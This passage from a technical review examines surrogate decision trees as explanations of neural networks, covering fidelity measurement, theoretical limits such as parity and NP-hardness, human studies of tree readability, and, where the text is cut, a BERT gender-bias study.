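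Since these probabilities change smoothly with the weights, a computer can adjust all the nodes together, much as it trains a neural network, whereas Trepan chooses one test at a time and never revises it. Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's probabilities, which contain information the labels lack, such as how much a particular 3 looks like an 8.

The network classified 99.21% of new digits correctly. A tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45% when trained on the true labels alone, and 96.76% when it also learned from the network, which closed about half of the gap. On a data set of printed capital letters described by simple measurements, learning from a group of networks improved a tree of depth 9 from 78.0% to 81.0%, but the group itself reached 95.9%, so most of the gap remained.

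A full tree of depth 8 has 255 tests. To follow one decision, a reader has to examine eight of them, with 6,272 pixel weights in total. Printing each test's weights as a picture makes this easier. One test near the bottom of a smaller tree separates 3s from 8s, and its picture shows the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8.

Frosst and Hinton wanted the tree to replace the network, and they write that it "works in a completely different way". Its tests are therefore weak evidence about the network's reasoning. For the board game Connect Four, for example, the test at the root separated games played near the edges from games played in the centre. This may be useful to know about the game, but nothing shows that the network makes the same distinction. Frosst and Hinton also report only accuracy, not fidelity.

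### Trees over internal features

A network's early layers turn pixels into internal features that are more useful for telling classes apart. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, keep these layers and replace only the rest of the network with a tree. The tree's inputs are the outputs of neurons in one layer, and each test is a multivariate split that uses a small share of them. The method minimises

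classification loss + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all weights in the tests).

The method starts from a full tree with random weights and improves it one level at a time. At each level, it holds the rest of the tree fixed, finds which branch gives the better result for each example, and adjusts the tests to send the examples that way. The penalty λ pushes weights to zero, and a test disappears from the tree when all its weights reach zero.

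The larger of the two networks was a version of VGG16, an image classifier, retrained to distinguish 16 kinds of animals, vehicles and other subjects. The tree had access to 8,192 neurons.

| Model | Tests | Neurons used | Error on new images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 network | – | 8,192 | 6.79% |
| Sparse multivariate tree, λ = 1 | 19 | 1,366 | 7.90% |
| Sparse multivariate tree, λ = 33 | 15 | 408 | 9.56% |
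| Single-variable tree (CART) | 690 | 619 | 21.2% |

The tree with λ = 33 has exactly one leaf for each of the 16 classes. On MNIST, a tree with 13 tests had an error of 1.67%, compared with 0.61% for the network, LeNet5.

Hada and colleagues trained the trees on the true labels, not on the networks' predictions. They argue that this makes no difference because the networks made almost no errors on the training images. But VGG16 was wrong on 6.79% of new images, and the tree could be wrong on different ones. They give no number for how often the tree and network agree, only a grid of colours in which their predictions look almost identical.

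They did, however, test whether the neurons in the tree matter to the network. These neurons never have negative outputs, and the constants in the tree's tests are practically zero. If we set every neuron with a positive weight in a test to 0, the weighted sum can't be positive, so every image takes the same branch. By repeating this at each test on a path, and slightly raising the neurons that favour the path, they could send every image to a chosen leaf, such as "bald eagle". When they made the same changes inside the original network, the network assigned nearly all images to the chosen class, for each of the 16 classes. The network also still classified well when it could use only the 17% of neurons that appear in the tree with λ = 1.

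This is much better evidence than matching outputs, because it comes from changing the network itself. It shows that the tree found neurons that matter to the network. It doesn't show that the network applies the tree's tests in order, since the network's remaining layers may well combine all of these neurons at once. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, someone who studies a surrogate is interpreting the surrogate. They also say there is no systematic method for working out what the neurons represent, which a reader still has to do. The order in which the tree separates the classes offers some hints. For instance, it puts speedboats and container ships on the same branch as killer whales and coral reefs.

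### Neural-Backed Decision Trees

To give the tests names, *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces only the final layer of an image classifier with a tree. The original layer has a list of weights for each class and picks the class with the highest weighted sum. The method pairs the classes with the most similar weights, such as cat and dog, then pairs the pairs, and so on until all the classes are under one root. Each node gets the average weights of the classes below it. At each node, the tree turns the weighted sums of the two branches into probabilities. It then multiplies the probabilities along each path and outputs the class with the highest product.

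For example, suppose the root gives animals 55% and vehicles 45%. Among the animals, the best class gets 50%, for a product of 27.5%. Among the vehicles, the best class gets 95%, for a product of 42.75%. The tree chooses the vehicle even though the root favoured animals. Comparing the products makes the tree more accurate because later tests can outweigh an uncertain early one. But the image no longer follows one path in the usual sense, and the path shown to the user leaves out the alternatives the calculation also used.

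On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, the tree was right on 76.60% of images and the original network on 77.23%. Reaching this accuracy required training the network further, with a penalty for wrong turns at the tree's nodes. Without the penalty, a tree built on another network, ResNet18, was right on only 61.93% of images in a 100-class collection, compared with 75.92% for the network. Training with the penalty raised the tree's accuracy to 77.09% but also changed the network's weights, so the final tree describes the retrained network better than the original one. Wan and colleagues measured the tree's accuracy but not its fidelity to the network.

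The names come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by category. If the classes below a node are cat and dog, the most specific category they share is mammal, so "mammal" becomes the node's supposed meaning. To test such names, Wan and colleagues trained a tree on images from only ten classes, then gave it images of things outside those classes. If a node really separates animals from vehicles, it should send an elephant to the animal side.

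| Supposed meaning of the test | New classes | Tree's node correct | Original network correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 74.79% | 66.08% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 54.89% | 45.50% |
| Carnivore or ungulate (hoofed animal) | 19 | 67.78% | 51.37% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 77.78% | 69.33% |

A node that guessed at random would be right half the time, so the name "placental or vertebrate" has little support. The comparison with the network may also be unfair for the narrower categories, because the network can label a new hoofed animal "ship", while the node has only two options. *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), from the same group, reports that WordNet provides names for only some of the nodes on ImageNet itself.

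Wan and colleagues also tested whether the paths help people. In one survey, participants had to pick the misclassified image out of three. They chose correctly in 237 of 600 responses when they saw the tree's path without its final step, and in 87 of 600 when they saw heat maps of the important pixels. Wan and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement. But random guessing would give about 200 correct responses, so participants did only slightly better than chance with the path and much worse than chance with the heat maps.

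Another survey used images too blurred for people to recognise on their own. Participants accepted the tree's answer in 52% of responses, although it was right on only 30% of the images. Wan and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the model, but at least about 130 of the 600 responses accepted a wrong answer.

### Estimating fidelity from accuracy

When researchers report only accuracy, we can still bound fidelity. If the network is right on a share a of the test inputs and the tree on a share b, then both are right, and so agree, on a share of at least a + b − 1. On a share of at least |a − b|, one is right and the other is wrong, so they disagree. Fidelity therefore lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|.

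| Surrogate | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Possible fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft tree, MNIST | 99.21% | 96.76% | 95.97–97.55% |
| Soft tree, letters | 95.9% | 81.0% | 76.9–85.1% |
| Sparse multivariate tree, MNIST | 99.39% | 98.33% | 97.72–98.94% |
| Sparse multivariate tree, VGG16 (λ = 1) | 93.21% | 92.10% | 85.31–98.89% |
| Neural-Backed Decision Tree, ImageNet | 77.23% | 76.60% | 53.83–99.37% |

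On MNIST, both models are nearly always right, so their accuracies almost completely determine fidelity. ImageNet has the smallest accuracy gap in the table but the widest range of possible fidelity. The tree and the original network could disagree on almost half the images and still have the same reported accuracies. The true fidelity is probably much higher than that implies, because the two share most of their layers, but someone would have to measure it.

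### Training a network that a tree can imitate

The retraining in Neural-Backed Decision Trees is one way to make a network easier to imitate. Tree regularisation, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2018, is another. During training, it penalises the network according to the average number of tests an input passes through in a tree fitted to the network. Training requires calculating how a small change in the weights would affect the penalty, and a tree-building program can't calculate this. A second network therefore learns to predict the average number of tests from the weights.

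This is slow. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, needed 471 seconds to apply it to a breast cancer data set with 569 records, and got usable results on only three of their eight data sets. Their own method took 6 seconds on the same data. It adds a penalty that can be calculated directly from the weights:

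penalty = λ₁ × Σ ‖W‖₁ + λ₂ × Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖₁.

The sums run over the network's layers, W is a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix (1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere), and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of all entries. The λ₁ term pushes most weights to zero. A first-layer unit with only one nonzero weight switches on when a single variable crosses a threshold, which is a single-variable split. The λ₂ term pushes the weight vectors of different units toward right angles, so that the units don't all test the same variable.

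Schaaf and colleagues then fitted ordinary trees to the networks' outputs. Among the penalised networks that predicted as well as an unpenalised one, they selected the network with the shortest tree.

| Task | Records | Hidden units | Fidelity without penalty | Fidelity with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital readmission (diabetes) | 100,000 | 56 | 81% | 92% |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 768 | 24 | 86% | 90% |
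| Survival on the Titanic | 891 | 175 | 89% | 94% |
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 48 | 94% | 95% |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 8,124 | 16 | 98% | 98% |

The penalty helped most where the ordinary network was hardest to imitate. It did not help on an artificial problem with two variables and a curved border, where fidelity was 96% without the penalty and 95% with it. This is expected because single-variable splits can only approximate a curve with steps.

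A stronger penalty can raise fidelity to 100%, but it may leave little in the network to explain. One network trained on mushroom data became so simple that its tree tested only whether the mushroom has no odour. Schaaf and colleagues note that such a tree is hardly informative.

They also trained ten networks for each of several settings, changing only the random starting weights, and extracted a tree from each. On the readmission task, trees that applied 16 tests to an average input had 98% fidelity to their own networks, but all ten trees gave the same answer on only 59% of the test cases. The networks evidently differed, so the explanation of one would not carry over to another trained on the same data.

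This approach helps only people who control the training. An outside auditor has to take the network as it is, and there may be no small tree that imitates it faithfully.

### Surrogate trees since 2025

Most of these measurements date from 1995 to 2022. More recent work still uses surrogate trees, mainly for data in tables. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) introduced a program that answers questions about a decision tree, which may itself be a surrogate for another model. In its example, a tree uses the room temperature and the warmth added by a heater to predict whether a cup of water is liquid. Given only a room temperature of −10 °C, the program works out that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. Trepan's users would have had to find that range by trying individual values or working through the tree by hand.

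Such answers are exact for the tree, but they apply to the original model only if the tree is faithful, as State and colleagues emphasise. An overall fidelity of 95% may not be enough for some questions. Users often want to know the smallest change that would alter a decision, and the answer lies right at one of the tree's borders. A surrogate's borders are usually slightly misplaced, so its disagreements with the network are likely to be concentrated there. Running the network on the suggested change is a quick check. Reporting fidelity separately for each leaf also helps, and State and colleagues treat this figure as the leaf's confidence.

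Many current methods explain only individual cases, not the whole model. This is true of 13 of the 17 tools for tabular data that State and colleagues compare, a set that includes their own. Some of the 13 build a small tree from artificial inputs close to the case, where a few tests may be enough. Methods that try to cover a whole network still face the trade-off between fidelity and readability, as in the comparison of surrogates for an essay-scoring network.

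## When does a small faithful tree exist, and can it be found?

Trepan's trees of about ten tests matched the predictions of small networks on most new cases, but some small networks compute functions that no small tree of single-variable splits can approximate. Even when a small tree exists, finding it can take an impractical amount of computation unless the network's activations encode the tree's steps in a simple way.

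### Parity

The parity function takes d bits (inputs that are 0 or 1) and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Changing any one bit changes the output, so a tree with single-variable splits has to test every bit on every path. If a path left one bit untested, two inputs that differ only in that bit would reach the same leaf, and the leaf would be wrong about one of them. The tree therefore needs 2^d leaves, which is 1,048,576 for d = 20.

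Accepting some errors hardly helps. Suppose all 2^d inputs are equally likely. A leaf whose path leaves some bit untested holds as many odd inputs as even ones, so it is right half the time. A leaf whose path tests all d bits holds a single input and can be right about it. If the tree has L leaves that each hold a single input, the share of inputs it gets right is at most

L/2^d + ½ · (1 − L/2^d) = ½ + L/2^(d+1).

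For an error of at most e, this share must be at least 1 − e, so L ≥ (1 − 2e) · 2^d. With 20 bits, a fidelity of 95% requires about 944,000 leaves. A tree with 1,000 leaves has a fidelity of at most 50.05%.

A network can compute the same function with one hidden layer of d units. If s is the number of ones in the input, then

parity = relu(s) − 2·relu(s − 1) + 2·relu(s − 2) − 2·relu(s − 3) + …,

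with d terms in total. The sum zigzags between 0 and 1 as s grows. At s = 3, for example, it is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. For 20 bits, this network has only 440 weights and constants.

Trees with other tests can be much smaller. Every hidden unit in this network depends only on s, so the exact conversion into multivariate splits, such as "s > 7", gives a tree with 21 reachable leaves, one for each possible number of ones. A single split on "is the number of ones odd?" gives a tree with two leaves, but someone would have to know in advance to include that test. If we allowed any test, "does the network output 1?" would give a perfect tree that explains nothing, so the question of whether a small tree exists only makes sense for a fixed set of simple tests.

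Another option is a decision diagram, which is like a tree except that branches can merge. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, such diagrams can compactly express patterns like parity that need exponentially many leaves in a tree. After each bit, the diagram only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For 20 bits it needs 39 tests, one for the first bit and two for each of the others.

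Parity is an extreme case because any 19 of the 20 bits give no information about the answer. In a task like diagnosing heart disease, single variables are informative, which is probably why small trees did well there. Parity rules out a general guarantee that a small faithful tree exists, but it doesn't show how often networks trained on real data lack one.

### Three possibilities

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, worked out what can happen for a given set of tests. Let c be the yes/no function that the network computes, H the set of allowed tests, and P the distribution of inputs. The depth of a tree is the number of tests on its longest path. For an error ε, let

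depth(ε | P) = the smallest depth of a tree with tests from H that disagrees with c on at most a share ε of the inputs from P.

The theorem requires H to have a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a limit to how many points its tests can separate in every possible way. Single-variable splits and multivariate splits on a fixed number of variables both qualify. Exactly one of the following is then true:

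- **Not approximable:** for some P and some ε > 0, no finite tree has an error of ε or less.
- **Approximable but not interpretable:** a finite tree exists for every P and every ε > 0, but there is no function f such that, for every P, depth(ε | P) ≤ f(ε) once ε is small enough.
- **Uniformly interpretable:** there is a number κ such that depth(ε | P) ≤ κ for every P and every ε > 0.

Suppose a network outputs 1 inside a disc of radius 1 and 0 outside it. If a tree's tests can only use the horizontal coordinate, the tree gives the same answer for the centre (0, 0) and the point (0, 2), which lies outside the disc. If half the inputs are at each point, every such tree has an error of 50%, so none can approximate the disc.

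If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can approximate the disc as closely as we like with a polygon. But the closer the inputs lie to the edge of the disc, the more sides the polygon needs. No fixed depth works for every distribution of inputs, so the disc is approximable but not interpretable.

The disc becomes uniformly interpretable if no inputs fall in a gap around its edge. For example, if no inputs lie between radius 1 and radius 1.1, a regular octagon drawn around the disc fits into the gap, since its corners are about 1.08 from the centre. A tree with eight tests, one per side, then makes no errors. A gap of 0.01 requires a polygon with 23 sides.

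Bressan and colleagues prove that no function lies in between, with a required depth that grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks. Their proof has two cases, depending on whether there is some depth at which, for every distribution, a tree beats a coin flip by a fixed margin. If there is, then for any finite sample of inputs, a limited number of such trees can be right on every input by majority vote. Attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every new leaf, and so on, turns the vote into one tree whose depth doesn't depend on P or ε. If there is no such depth, then for every depth there is a distribution on which no tree up to that depth achieves the margin. A suitable mixture of these distributions makes the required depth exceed any proposed f.

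For sets of tests with infinite VC dimension, the depth in the uniformly interpretable case grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε). Bressan and colleagues don't know whether it ever has to grow.

The theorem is less useful in practice than it may seem, because a function can count as "interpretable" even when its tree is too large for a person to read. Every function of 20 bits is uniformly interpretable with single-variable splits, because a tree of depth 20 can test every bit. For parity, κ is 20 and the tree has over a million leaves. The same argument applies to any input stored as a fixed number of bits. A network that takes MNIST images, which have 784 pixels of 8 bits each, has a κ of at most 6,272, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the true value for a given network is 10 or 6,000.

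The tree may also be different for each P and ε, so a faithful tree may stop being faithful when the inputs change. The theorem proves only that the tree exists. Bressan and colleagues do not address how much data or computation it would take to find it.

### Finding the smallest tree

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that one version of the search for an optimal decision tree is NP-hard. Their result left open whether the search is easier for someone who can run a network on any input. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, showed that in general it is not.

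Suppose a decision tree with s leaves computes a function of n bits exactly, and we would accept a tree with C times as many leaves that disagrees with the function on a small share ε of inputs. Koch and colleagues prove that for every constant C there is an ε for which finding such a tree is NP-hard, even if we can query the function on any inputs we choose. They had already proved this for C = 1 in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023).

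The proof uses the vertex cover problem. Given some points and lines between them, the task is to choose as few points as possible so that every line has a chosen point at one of its ends. The proof assigns one bit to each point and defines a function that outputs 1 if exactly two bits are 1 and a line joins their points. A tree can begin by testing the bits of the chosen points. If they are all 0, no line can join two points whose bits are 1, so the tree outputs 0. Fewer chosen points make a smaller tree, so a fast method for finding small trees would also give a fast way to find small covers, a problem known to be NP-hard.

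Koch and colleagues use a padded version of this function, which by itself only shows that it is hard to get within a few percent of the smallest size. To extend the result to any constant factor, they take the parity of several separate copies of the function, which multiplies the gaps. For example, a gap of 1% becomes a factor of 2 with 70 copies.

In 1989, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published the fastest known general algorithm for finding a tree that may be larger than necessary. If a tree with s leaves exists over n variables, the algorithm takes n^(O(log s)) steps and can return a tree with that many leaves. For 100 variables and 32 leaves, that is 100^5, or 10 billion, ignoring constants. Koch and colleagues report no progress since then on an algorithm that returns smaller trees.

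Finding the smallest tree equivalent to a given one is also NP-hard, even if the new tree only has to agree with the old one on a small given set of inputs. So we can't rely on converting a network into an exact tree and then shrinking it.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, however, and many practical cases are easier. The 2026 survey reports that leading general-purpose solvers for such optimisation problems became between a thousand and a million times faster after the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. Several programs now find provably optimal trees for data sets of moderate size. Another program, SPLIT, optimises only the top levels of the tree exactly and chooses the tests near the leaves one at a time. Its trees are only nearly optimal, but it finds them much faster. These programs learn from labelled examples, and a network can supply the labels.

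The survey also mentions several studies in which optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than trees built one test at a time. This suggests that one-at-a-time methods often come reasonably close, at least on those studies' data sets.

### Reading the tree from the activations

The hardness results apply to someone who can only run the network. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, showed that the problem becomes much easier with access to the activations, if they encode the tree in the right way. His theorem assumes the following:

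- The inputs are d bits, and the network computes exactly the same function as some tree with s nodes and depth r.
- For every path from the root to a node, a weighted sum of the network's activations equals 1 if the input satisfies all tests on the path, and 0 otherwise. This is the linear representation property, and it has to hold for every possible input.
- The list of weights in each of these sums has length at most τ, and the list of activations has length at most B. (Length here means the square root of the sum of squares.)

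Suppose the tree first tests whether a patient smokes and then, for smokers, whether the patient is over 60. One weighted sum of activations has to indicate whether the patient smokes, another whether the patient smokes and is over 60, and so on for each path. The algorithm searches for such statements:

1. Start with the empty statement, which is true of every input.
2. Extend each statement by one condition in every possible way. With 100 variables, the first round gives 200 statements, two for each variable.
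3. For each new statement, fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether the statement is true. This is called a linear probe. Keep the statement if the probe is accurate enough.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the statements are as long as the tree's paths.
5. Combine the statements into the tree that agrees with the network most often. A technique called dynamic programming does this efficiently by solving small subtrees first and reusing the results.

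Without step 3, the search would have to consider about 2.5 billion statements for 100 variables and depth 5. Boix-Adserà proves that at most 2^(3k+4) · τ² · B² statements with k conditions can pass the probe, so the search remains manageable if τ and B are moderate.

| Inputs | Running the network only | Using the activations as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | roughly d² · (s/ε)^(O(log((log s)/ε))) steps | polynomial in d, s, 1/ε, τ, B and the number of neurons |
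| Arbitrary | NP-hard | polynomial in the same quantities and 2^r |

The gain is modest for uniform inputs, because the best method that only runs the network already takes nearly polynomial time. The gain is much larger for arbitrary inputs, but the running time then also depends on 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. Uniform inputs avoid this dependence because each test splits them in half, so very few reach the deepest nodes and the algorithm can ignore those nodes. With other distributions, most inputs might follow one long path, so the algorithm can't safely ignore the nodes at its end. The dependence isn't a problem for a balanced tree, where 2^r is about the number of leaves. But a chain-shaped tree with just 21 leaves can have a depth of 20, which makes 2^r more than a million.

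Boix-Adserà also proves that if trees can match every network in some collection as closely as we like, the number of inputs needed for an error of ε grows only as 1/ε, regardless of the size of the networks. Data are therefore not always the main obstacle, but the proof doesn't give an efficient algorithm.

To test the method, he generated five random trees of each depth from 2 to 5 over 100 yes/no variables and trained a five-layer network on each. The training sets had 100,000 examples, or a million for depth 5. In step 3, his program kept the k statements with the best probes in each round instead of requiring a fixed accuracy.

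| Depth | k | Average number of probes | Share of all possible statements | Inputs on which the extracted tree was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 2,141 | 11% | 100% for all five trees |
| 3 | 50 | 18,341 | 1.4% | 100% for all five trees |
| 4 | 200 | 93,519 | 0.15% | 100% for all five trees |
| 5 | 10 | 7,930 | 0.0003% | 69–81% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 539,362 | 0.02% | 97–100% |

The method recovered nearly all of the trees while trying a tiny share of the possible statements. But at depth 5, it had to fit over half a million probes to recover a tree with at most 32 leaves. With d variables, a single round can need up to 2·d·k probes, which is 20 million for d = 10,000 and k = 1,000.

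### How realistic are the assumptions?

The networks in these experiments had learned from data labelled by a small tree. Most real tasks don't come with such a tree. Even the surrogate trees that did well on medical and voting data disagreed with their networks on several percent of cases, so those trees don't satisfy the assumption of an exact match. One can still run the algorithm on such a network and measure the fidelity of the result, but the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Boix-Adserà shows that when no tree is exact, finding the best available one can require far more data. He leaves experiments beyond synthetic trees to future work.

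He supports the linear representation property with more than 20 empirical studies in which weighted sums of a network's activations represent meaningful properties of the input. These studies are good evidence that networks often represent some properties this way, but the theorem requires every step of one particular tree to be represented this way, without error and for all inputs.

A network can compute the same function as a small tree and still lack this property. The parity network for two bits has the hidden units relu(x1 + x2) and relu(x1 + x2 − 1). An equivalent tree has four leaves and starts by testing one of the bits, say x1. But the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations, 1 and 0, so no weighted sum of the activations can show whether x1 is 1. The probe would reject the correct first test. Including the inputs among the activations would fix this for two bits,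 but not for three.

Another problem is that the algorithm uses uniformly random bits as inputs for the probes, even when the tree only has to match the network on some other distribution. For a network trained on patient records, many random combinations would describe impossible patients. Such cases were absent from training, so there is little reason to expect the network's activations to represent the tree's steps correctly for them. One could use real records instead, but the proof that few statements pass the probe relies on uniform inputs.

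The theorem also covers only yes/no variables. Someone could turn an age into a yes/no variable by choosing a threshold, but would have to guess which threshold the network uses or include many. For images and text, single pixels or words are rarely useful tests.

### Can a shallow network represent a tree?

Boix-Adserà starts from a network that computes a tree. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) examines how difficult it is for a ReLU network with one hidden layer to compute one. The paper measures this difficulty by Radon total variation, which is essentially the smallest total size of the weights that such a network needs to represent a function, even with infinitely many units.

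For a function of one variable, the Radon total variation depends on how much the slope changes in total. A tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. If we replace the jump with a ramp of width 0.01, the slope rises from 0 to 100 and falls back to 0, a total change of 200. Narrower ramps give larger totals, and for an actual jump the total is infinite. Kumar's main result is that the Radon total variation is infinite for trees with any number of variables. One-hidden-layer networks whose Radon total variation stays below a fixed limit therefore can't approximate a tree's output to arbitrary accuracy.

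Smoothing the tree by replacing each test with a ramp or an S-shaped curve generally still gives an infinite value when the tests involve two or more variables. Blurring the whole function with a bell curve gives a finite value, but Kumar's upper limit on it grows exponentially with the number of variables. The true value might grow more slowly.

The result is different if only the yes/no answer matters. For a single box-shaped region, such as the inputs that reach one leaf, Kumar constructs a smooth score with finite Radon total variation. The score equals 1 inside the box and is lower outside, so a cutoff at 1 recovers the box exactly. However, a network with a finite number of units may only approximate the score, and because the cutoff is at the highest possible score, even a tiny error inside the box can change the answer.

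Kumar trained networks with 8 to 256 hidden units to recognise a box in five dimensions. An estimate of complexity based on the squared weights rose from 24 for the smallest network to 375 for the largest.

Kumar's results show that a tree and a network can give the same yes/no answer on every input even though the network's score differs from the tree's output. So if a hospital ranks patients by a network's risk score, a tree with 100% fidelity on the yes/no answers might still describe the ranking poorly. Because Kumar studies networks that imitate trees, the results don't show whether a small tree can imitate a given network. They also don't cover networks with more than one hidden layer.

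### What a tree makes easier

A computer can answer questions about a tree that may be infeasible to answer about a network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares trees with networks on four such questions, for models with yes/no inputs and outputs. The table uses a rejected loan application as an example, and "fast" means in time polynomial in the size of the model.

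| Question | Tree with single-variable splits | Single weighted sum | ReLU network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the smallest number of facts to change for approval? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts guarantee rejection? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees rejection? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing facts lead to approval? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

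Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any of the problems in the table that are not marked "fast", and researchers believe that the Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete ones are harder than the NP-complete ones. To find the fewest changes to an applicant's details that would make a tree approve them, a computer can count the tests the applicant fails on the path to each "approve" leaf and take the lowest count. For a network, it may have to try a huge number of combinations in the worst case.

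The exception is the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision, which is hard to find even for a tree. The tests on an applicant's path always guarantee the decision, but some may be unnecessary. Suppose the root tests whether the applicant owns a home, and both branches then reject anyone without a job. The path for an unemployed homeowner includes both facts, although unemployment alone guarantees rejection. A reader who takes the whole path as the reason would wrongly think that owning a home mattered.

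Some of the advantages in the table also don't carry over to trees with multivariate splits, which the exact conversions of ReLU networks produce. A tree with one such split is a weighted sum with a threshold, for which counting is already #P-complete.

Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures what people mean by interpretability, and they consider only the worst case. They also measure each model against its own size. The time needed for counting grows moderately with the number of leaves in a tree, but the parity tree for 20 bits has over a million leaves, while the network has 440 weights and constants. Converting a network into a tree makes these questions easier only if the tree is not vastly larger than the network.

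## Can a reader see a learned bias in the tree?

A reader can see a learned bias if the tree is small, tests the relevant variable under a recognisable name, and agrees with the network about the people the bias affects. Controlled studies suggest that most people can follow a path through a small tree but are worse at noticing something nobody told them to look for. A tree can agree with a network on 95% of cases and still omit a bias completely.

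### How well people read small trees

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues gave people trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. Of the 69 participants, 52 completed the whole survey: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists.

| Task | Correct answers | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- |
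| Find the class of a given animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Say what would have to change for the animal to get another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find an unusual property within a class, such as birds that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Looking for an unknown bias is most like the last task, because the reader has to search the tree for something surprising. Experts got 89% of that task's questions right and students 64%. So even if a tree's developers find it easy to read, other readers may miss a good deal in it.

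Piltaver and colleagues varied several properties of decision trees and found that the depth of the leaf people needed to reach had the largest effect. When participants classified animals, a deeper leaf significantly increased answering time in 13 of 18 comparisons. The total number of leaves mattered less, especially when the answer was near the root. Readers may therefore be slower to find a bias against a small group, because tree-building programs usually put the tests that separate the most cases at the top, and a test that affects few people tends to end up near the bottom.

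Wording also matters. Checking a negated statement slowed participants down more than extra leaves or depth did. Participants strongly preferred trees with meaningful variable names to the same trees with meaningless ones, which is a problem for trees that test unnamed neurons.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied sets of if-then rules, which are similar to trees because each path through a tree is a rule. Their rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online but analysed only 367, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already use such rules fairly well.

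Each extra line in the rules added about 1 second to the time people took to answer. Each new concept, a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly, added about 6 seconds. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was named and defined separately than when its conditions were written out wherever they were needed. Lage and colleagues had expected naming to make people faster. These results suggest that counting nodes is a poor measure of readability for trees like Trepan's, in which one test can combine several conditions.

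None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed them down instead of causing errors. However, people made significantly more errors when asked whether changing one fact would change the outcome than when asked only to apply the rules. Piltaver and colleagues found a similar difference between classifying an animal and explaining what would have to change. Someone checking for bias has to answer this kind of question, such as whether the decision would have been different if the applicant were a man.

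A tree may not be the best format. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared formats for credit decisions, using business students who had no experience with any of them. The students were more accurate with decision tables, which list each combination of conditions with its outcome, and preferred them. But a table can grow quickly with the number of variables, so this advantage may be limited to small models.

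### Misreading a rule

People can follow a rule correctly and still misjudge how much evidence supports it. Rule-learning programs usually report a rule's confidence and its support. Confidence is the share of cases matching the rule that have the predicted outcome, and support is the share of all cases that both match the rule and have that outcome. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) points out that people tend to give too much weight to confidence and too little to support. Psychologists have found the same error even among colleagues who know statistics.

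Suppose one leaf of a tree rejects young women and matches the network's answer in 9 of 10 cases, while another rejects people with low incomes and matches it in 80 of 100. The first leaf's rate is higher, at 90% against 80%, but less certain. With only ten cases, its true rate could easily be anywhere between about 56% and 99.7%, compared with 71% to 87% for the second leaf. Kliegr and colleagues recommend showing counts, such as "80 out of 100", because people make fewer errors with counts than with percentages. If the tree imitates a network, its builder can also run the network on more cases that reach the leaf.

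In his doctoral thesis, Kliegr analysed nearly 3,000 human judgements of rules and found evidence that people neglect support. He found only limited evidence for another suspected error, misreading the word "and". In everyday language, "customers in France and Germany" means people in either country, but in a rule "and" means both conditions must hold.

### Extracting gender bias from BERT

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) used surrogate trees to look for gender bias in four language models, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. These models date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards, with roughly 110 to 355 million parameters. They learned to fill in a missing word in a sentence.

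Ozaki and colleagues took their sentences from Blum and colleagues (2023). Each sentence has a blank followed by a birth period, a place and an occupation, as in "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer." There are 5 periods, 9 places and 8 occupations (nurse, fashion designer, dancer, footballer, industrialist, boxer, singer and violinist), which gives 360 possible sentences. The tree receives each sentence as 22 yes/no variables, one for each period, place and occupation, with three set to "yes". It predicts whether the model fills the blank with "he" or "she".

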